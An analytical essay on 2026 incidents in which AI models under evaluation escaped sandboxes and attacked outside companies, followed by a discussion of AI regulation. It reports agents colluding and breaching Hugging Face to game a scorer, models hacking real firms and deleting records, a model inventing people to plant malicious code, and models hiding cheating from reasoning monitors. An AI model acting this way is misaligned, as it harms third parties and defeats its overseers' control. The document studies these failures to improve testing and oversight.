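The models got out and, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems. They also misused systems belonging to customers of two other companies and took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,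 companies say*.

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get past.

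The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

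OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After an alarm on 27 June, staff found more of this activity but advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents overloaded a shared server. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner.

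METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the only detailed account of that comes from OpenAI.

### Breaches in other tests

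After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

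One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed anything.

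Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and took a more serious view of the others. In July it had mostly blamed the set-up, because the models kept describing what they saw as a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the malicious-software case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Mythos 5, kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also disclosed that the model in the first case had deleted some of the victim's records.

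Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. An unnamed source told Mann that the model had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026).

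Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google. When several companies rely on one contractor, one bad practice there can defeat all their precautions at once, just as the failure of one relay station in 1961 cut the links to all three American radar sites.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. Agents took actions outside the test's scope in ten of the runs, including nine of the 43 with Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its first alarm and has found no resulting harm outside them.

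Anthropic's rate was far lower, with three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000. At that rate, a company that carried out 100,000 such runs would still expect about two incidents.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem. It soon restarted the internal ones but paused external tests of unreleased models for longer, resuming them by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

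Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now run cyber tests without internet access by default and check the isolation before each evaluation. They should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and confirm that every task has a solution. Prompts must include an instruction not to use the internet, whereas the old ones only stated that there was no access. A monitor must be able to stop a run in progress.

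OpenAI disabled the test that led to the break-in, locked away the model mainly responsible and rebuilt its sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company used lessons from this incident to improve the monitoring. AISI will now require a specific reason for internet access and watch its tests as they run.

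### The comparison with pathogen research

Testing dangerous AI capabilities resembles the gain-of-function experiments on bird flu in some ways. In both, researchers deliberately bring out a dangerous property and rely on containment to prevent harm.

| | Gain-of-function experiment | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers do | Give a virus new properties | Remove safeguards from a model that already exists |
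| Worst plausible accident | A pandemic | Serious damage to other people's computer systems |
| What happens without the work | The altered virus does not exist | The company may release the model untested |

AI developers and testers have a worse containment record than high-containment laboratories, where accidents are rare. In 2026 alone, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI all reported or confirmed that models had acted against outside systems during tests. These are among the largest testers, and others may have had no incidents, but failures are clearly common. They have been much less harmful than a pandemic. The victims lost data and had to repair their systems, but nobody is known to have been physically hurt. The harm could grow if models improve faster than the sandboxes do.

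As with the bird flu experiments, researchers should first consider safer ways to learn the same thing, such as simulating the outside world. When Anthropic recreated the malicious-software case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Researchers could therefore study much of this behaviour without endangering anyone. Anthropic warns that these results might not carry over to the real internet, partly because the newer models wrote before every harmful act that their surroundings were simulated. Testers who want live internet access should have to show that resolving this uncertainty is worth the risk.

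Unlike an altered virus, an AI model that is too dangerous to test safely may soon have millions of users. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during the hacking test. But if customers ran a model 10,000 times as often as testers do, and each run were 100 times safer, there would still be 100 times as many incidents as in testing. The real number would probably be much lower, because customers seldom ask a model to hack into anything, but skipping the test would not remove the danger.

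However, this argument does not apply to every test. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing it could still help the company prepare for later models, but OpenAI could have delayed the tests until its sandboxes were stronger without releasing an untested model to the public.

Anthropic has also done something closer to gain-of-function research. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, to see whether this would cause worse behaviour. In later simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies and, to satisfy a scorer, gave advice on making biological weapons. Another language model invented the result of every action, so there was no real company to attack. The result supported the theory that cheating in training contributes to more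 dangerous behaviour, and companies can use this finding to fix their training. The remaining risk is that someone could steal the model or repeat the training for malicious purposes.

### The danger of a reassuring result

An evaluation can add to the risk even if nothing escapes. Managers who treat a good result as proof of safety may release a model they would otherwise have handled more carefully. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as the company later found. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real, although its models were running into that situation by accident.

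Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

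Testing still has benefits. Anthropic says American and British government testers "materially improved the security of our systems". The company has an interest in praising the partnership, but it also gave the testers access to safeguards that malicious users would otherwise have been the first to probe. Such tests are useful if developers fix the problems testers find and do not treat a clean result as a reason to drop other precautions.

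### Did alignment research speed up AI?

The longest-running dispute about alignment research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, because it is hard to write down exactly what a person wants. It also made language models much more useful. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, whose popularity brought the industry a great deal of money.

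Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that companies could have got most of its commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more profitable. He thought avoiding it might have slowed progress for a while, but people would then have underestimated what AI could do and faced a more sudden change later. He also argued that researchers needed to try this simple method before they could work on harder problems.

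Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He thought ChatGPT's success showed that RLHF mattered a great deal commercially. This is hard to dismiss, but ChatGPT's convenient chat page and free access may also have helped. Christiano's claim that others would have developed the method is plausible. RLHF probably brought the boom forward somewhat, though nobody can say by how much. The question is now mostly historical, since the major developers have used RLHF for years and would not stop if safety researchers did.

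A safety technique can be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI development. Suppose a technique reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent but makes dangerous systems arrive a month earlier. If another year of safety work would have reduced the chance by 2 percentage points, losing a month adds about 0.17 points, less than the 1 point the technique removes. The technique would do more harm than good only if it brought those systems forward by more than six months.

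In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether researchers could tell safety improvements from general ones. They combined each model's results on standard tests into a single capability score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores, including some for truthfulness, rose closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. This makes a rising score on such a benchmark poor evidence that safety research is working, though the correlation does not show that safety research made the models more capable.

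### Side effects of newer research

More recent work shows that training can also make misbehaviour harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use monitors to check this reasoning for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so a developer who relied only on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

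Developers can cause this by accident. Anthropic found that configuration errors had led some of its training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid. It also tested new monitors on the 2026 incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also treated the model's repeated claims about a simulation as true. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions as they happen did catch this behaviour, so a developer should not rely on written reasoning alone.

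Safety work also uses staff and computers that could otherwise go to capability work. In spring 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI temporarily stopped some of its training and delayed its largest planned run. These measures slowed development in the short term. Repairing the training tasks may later make the models more capable as well as better behaved, since a model learns little useful from a task it can only pass by cheating.

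### Safeguards that would restore the claim

Evaluators could remove much of the danger by keeping tests offline and excluding impossible tasks, but neither step is enough. OpenAI had tried to keep its models offline, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Impossible tasks are also hard to identify, because a task that every earlier model has failed may be the best test of a new one. Evaluators should run such tasks in the most secure sandbox and strictly limit how long an agent can keep trying.

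A test also needs someone watching it who has the authority to stop it. That person should not have to meet a release date. OpenAI's staff saw the warnings in May and June but lacked a clear rule for what to do. The sandbox, the monitor and the power to shut down a run should be separate enough that one fault cannot disable all three.

Outside investigators should examine serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, and accepts that these could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, a considerable improvement on six days at OpenAI. Companies should also have to report breaches promptly and pay for the damage. Otherwise the victims bear part of the cost of testing, and the company has too little reason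 to prevent another escape.

With these safeguards, testing a model that a company intends to release would be close to a no-regrets measure, provided that a bad result could delay or change the release. If the company would release the model regardless, the test could still help it choose safeguards, but would be harder to justify if the risk of escape were significant. A test that requires live internet access or an unusually capable prototype that nobody plans to release needs its own justification. An independent panel could review it beforehand, as the American government now requires for some pathogen research.

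Most alignment research poses no comparable risk of escape. Researchers who deliberately train dangerous models should keep them off real networks and protect their weights. Those who train models to behave better should also test them in situations that do not look like tests. They should report any gain in general capability alongside the gain in safety.

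## Do light AI rules lead to stronger ones or replace them?

Testing a model does the most good when a bad result can delay its release, but few American rules let anyone outside the company require a delay. State legislators have mostly required developers to publish information, and the White House has relied on voluntary promises. Supporters of these light rules expect them to lead to stronger ones (the stepping-stone hypothesis) as officials learn what to regulate and companies get used to oversight. Under the substitution hypothesis, legislators who pass a light rule feel they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in a stronger one.

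Suppose a disclosure law is worth 10 on its own, a law requiring safety tests is worth 100, and Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing the testing law. If the disclosure law raises that chance to 40 percent, its total value doubles to 20. If it lowers the chance to 20 percent, its total value falls to zero, and any larger drop makes it harmful. A light rule can therefore cost companies almost nothing and still fail the no-regrets test.

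### Build capacity now, regulate later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argue for light rules in their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to control them. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

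Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to write good ones later. Developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information, such as test results, to a secure government office. Employees could report serious dangers without being punished, even if their company had broken no law. Governments would hire more experts, test models themselves, and set voluntary security standards. Once the disclosure rules were working, auditors would check whether each company had an adequate safety policy and followed it.

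The essay also recommends letting agencies update definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would reduce risk while placing only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. This is believable for reporting, since a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have had about five companies each email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits would cost more. They also accept that most of the measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled, which makes the measures low-regret rather than no-regrets.

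The essay's argument about public spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital because they think even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify it. Like the loosest versions of the climate insurance argument, this reasoning could justify nearly any programme. Political capital is also scarce, and a senator who uses it on a disclosure law may have none left for a testing law.

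They advise people who want stricter rules to support the light ones anyway and keep campaigning for more. That is good advice only if light rules do little to displace stronger ones, and one of their own arguments gives a reason to doubt this. They oppose an early federal law that would preempt (override) state AI laws, because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would be unlikely to reverse the decision or add federal rules soon afterwards. For the same reason, a weak federal disclosure law could remain unchanged for years.

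Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies closely. The two objections can't be equally strong, since one is that a light rule leads to too much regulation and the other is that it leads to too little.

### Amodei's call for binding tests

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for light rules had passed. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst ones, while disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. He now writes that measures that keep options open, including transparency laws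 and export controls on chips, "are not enough".

His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and banks. He wants the United States to regulate advanced models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

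Amodei has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so compulsory tests would probably add less to its costs than to those of a smaller rival, and federal approval might reassure its customers. But the government could also block Anthropic's own models. Because of his interest, it matters who would write the tests and whether a company could choose its own tester.

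These details were missing from a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the test methods, risk thresholds or institutions that would assess the models. If Congress passed such a plan as written, companies could escape state laws immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace those laws might take years to develop.

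People who want to ban superintelligence think binding tests also fall far short. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers do not know how to make a superintelligence safe and would get no second chance after a failure. A test before release comes too late if the model can already escape from the developer's computers, and a model that understands the test may hide its intentions. Export controls slow Chinese developers but do not restrain American ones.

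The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this objection, because it came mainly from an internal prototype that a rule covering only releases would not have reached. But a ban has difficulties too. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research. AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei, so legislators would have to decide how much acceleration is too much.

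### From disclosure to audits

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Less than a year later, in 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which adds independent audits. The stepping-stone hypothesis predicts this order, with disclosure first and audits later.

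But California legislators had tried to require audits before SB 53, in the vetoed SB 1047, and then settled for a weaker law. Illinois legislators may have learned from California, but they could also have been responding to more capable models or to support from Anthropic. California itself has not yet moved from disclosure to audits, which would be a more direct test of the hypothesis.

There is better evidence that state laws influenced federal proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were preparing a bill expected to include some standards from California, Illinois and New York, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. OpenAI was urging Congress to build on the state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The resulting FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits,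 and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Companies had another reason to support a federal law, because it could spare them from following different rules in each state. State laws can therefore create pressure for a stronger or weaker federal law. The Trump administration wanted to remove many of the state rules. In December 2025 the president ordered agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

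### Did the White House Accord replace a law?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

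The accord looks like a substitute for legislation. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By 1 October a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

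The timing points to other causes. Two weeks before the signing, Trump was already dismissing attempts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and Johnson was largely deferring to him, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (Associated Press, 2026). On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled on the morning of 29 September, before the signing. The accord may have made it easier for Republicans to refuse a law, but most had already refused.

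Some of those involved treated the accord as a first step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord's text allows for legislators to write the steps into law later. A promise is weak evidence that stronger rules will follow, but if an external audit revealed serious problems and the companies published the results, legislators would have something specific to act on.

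An earlier presidential order is slightly better evidence that light rules replace stronger ones. In June Trump issued an order suggesting that companies let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Semafor quoted Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, as saying that before the order "we were willing to talk". The order may have made a deal harder, but Cantwell also complained that it was already June, with an election approaching.

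Senate Democrats did act on the fear that a weak rule would replace a stronger one the day after the accord. They blocked a bill on data centres' energy costs that the House had passed 417 to 3. It would have required state regulators only to consider making companies pay for new power infrastructure. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected that no company would have to comply, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill, which would direct the federal energy regulator to protect customers from these costs. Blocking the weaker bill did not end the effort, though the 3 November election results probably helped the second bill more than blocking the first did.

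### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger its models posed. In February 2026 it rewrote this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it starts to hurt its business, but not that the promise had displaced a law, since nobody has identified a binding rule that Congress would have passed without it. Competition explains the change more directly. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that continue, whereas a law could make them all pause. Four months later Amodei asked for binding rules, the opposite of what the substitution hypothesis would predict for the company.

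SB 53 did not prevent the change. It requires a large developer that materially changes its safety policy to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it allows the developer to weaken the policy. A disclosure law helps outsiders notice a broken promise, but they need some other way to respond.

### Does safety work give companies cover to race?

Critics of AI companies suspect that visible safety work makes racing look responsible. This is a form of moral hazard, and as with geoengineering, it could affect the public, governments and interested parties differently. Safety work could also affect the companies themselves. If better safeguards cut the risk from each new model by a fifth, but a company felt safer and released a quarter more models, the total risk would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

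The companies' safety work does not seem to have reassured the public. In an October 2026 survey, after the accord, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. In another poll, four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. People might have been even more worried without the companies' work, so these polls cannot rule out a small effect.

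In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, criticises executives who warn of catastrophe while seeking an exemption from competition law and a role in writing the rules. This combination would suit the companies, but rivals may need some protection from competition law to agree on a slower pace, so an executive who sincerely wants to slow down could make the same request. Hawley proposes making companies liable for the harm their agents cause, which would not require judging anyone's motives.

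The accord is a better example of a measure that may have given companies cover. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies gained the president's public endorsement without accepting any legal limit on what they build. It is not known whether they built faster as a result, and their pauses after the summer's break-ins suggest that safety concerns sometimes slowed them down.

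Disclosure can also increase pressure for regulation. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks nothing did more to build support for it in Congress than the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Senators used reports about the attack to argue for stronger rules. Congress could learn more about moral hazard by asking companies for records of their release decisions. The case that safety work creates moral hazard would be much stronger if the records showed that managers repeatedly cited it as a reason to move faster, and the safeguards later proved inadequate.

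### What the new Congress could pass

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
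|---|---|---|---|
| Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto override in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republican senators would probably support a safety bill, since Hawley and a few others already want stronger rules. Getting 11, along with 31 House Republicans, would be much harder. Wiblin therefore expects the first successes to be measures popular in both parties, or provisions attached to bills that the president can't easily veto. He mentions protection of model weights, tighter export controls, and more money for the government's AI testing centre. There may also be enough support for incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

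Chip controls may come first. By 1 December, House leaders of both parties supported adding them to the annual defence bill, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

Supporters of audits have several proposals to choose from. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. They would make the bill a better stepping stone to stronger rules if it passed, but losing his support would make it less likely to become law.

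Democrats can hold hearings without the president's approval. House committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of discovering them. By 4 December, Democrats were turning their attention from the Nvidia scandal to AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). State governments may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November, and Wiblin wants California to pass strong rules as a stopgap.

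Wiblin also expects another serious incident to change what Congress will accept, and urges people to draft good laws now while they have time to think. This is close to Winter and Bullock's argument for preparation, although he thinks the world already needs to slow the race. A government with experienced testers and a carefully drafted bill would respond better to a disaster than one with neither.

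### How climate policy differs

The 1992 climate plan also relied on voluntary programmes and existing powers, and Congress never followed it with a national limit on emissions. But some light climate rules did lead to stronger ones. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 set up voluntary reporting of greenhouse gas emissions, and 17 years later the Environmental Protection Agency made reporting compulsory for large emitters. California passed a law on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, and federal standards followed eight years later.

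AI developers could build far more dangerous systems in that time. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right, light rules that take even eight years to lead to stronger ones are not much better than light rules that replace them. If progress is slower, legislators will have more time to learn from disclosure before they need binding tests. The case for light rules therefore depends on timing more than Winter and Bullock suggest.

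Legislators have some better evidence on AI than their predecessors had on climate change in 1992. Warming shows up in averages over decades, and no single company causes a particular storm. An AI break-in, by contrast, has a date, a victim and computer records that can identify the company responsible. Several AI executives have also asked for binding rules, while many energy companies spent the 1990s lobbying against limits on emissions. But the worst AI risks have no track record, and small incidents may be a poor guide to them.

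Congress could write a light law in a way that makes it less likely to replace stronger rules. If a federal disclosure law overrode state laws for only three years, companies that wanted one national standard would need Congress to act again. That would give them a reason to negotiate over audits and testing instead of defending a weak law indefinitely.
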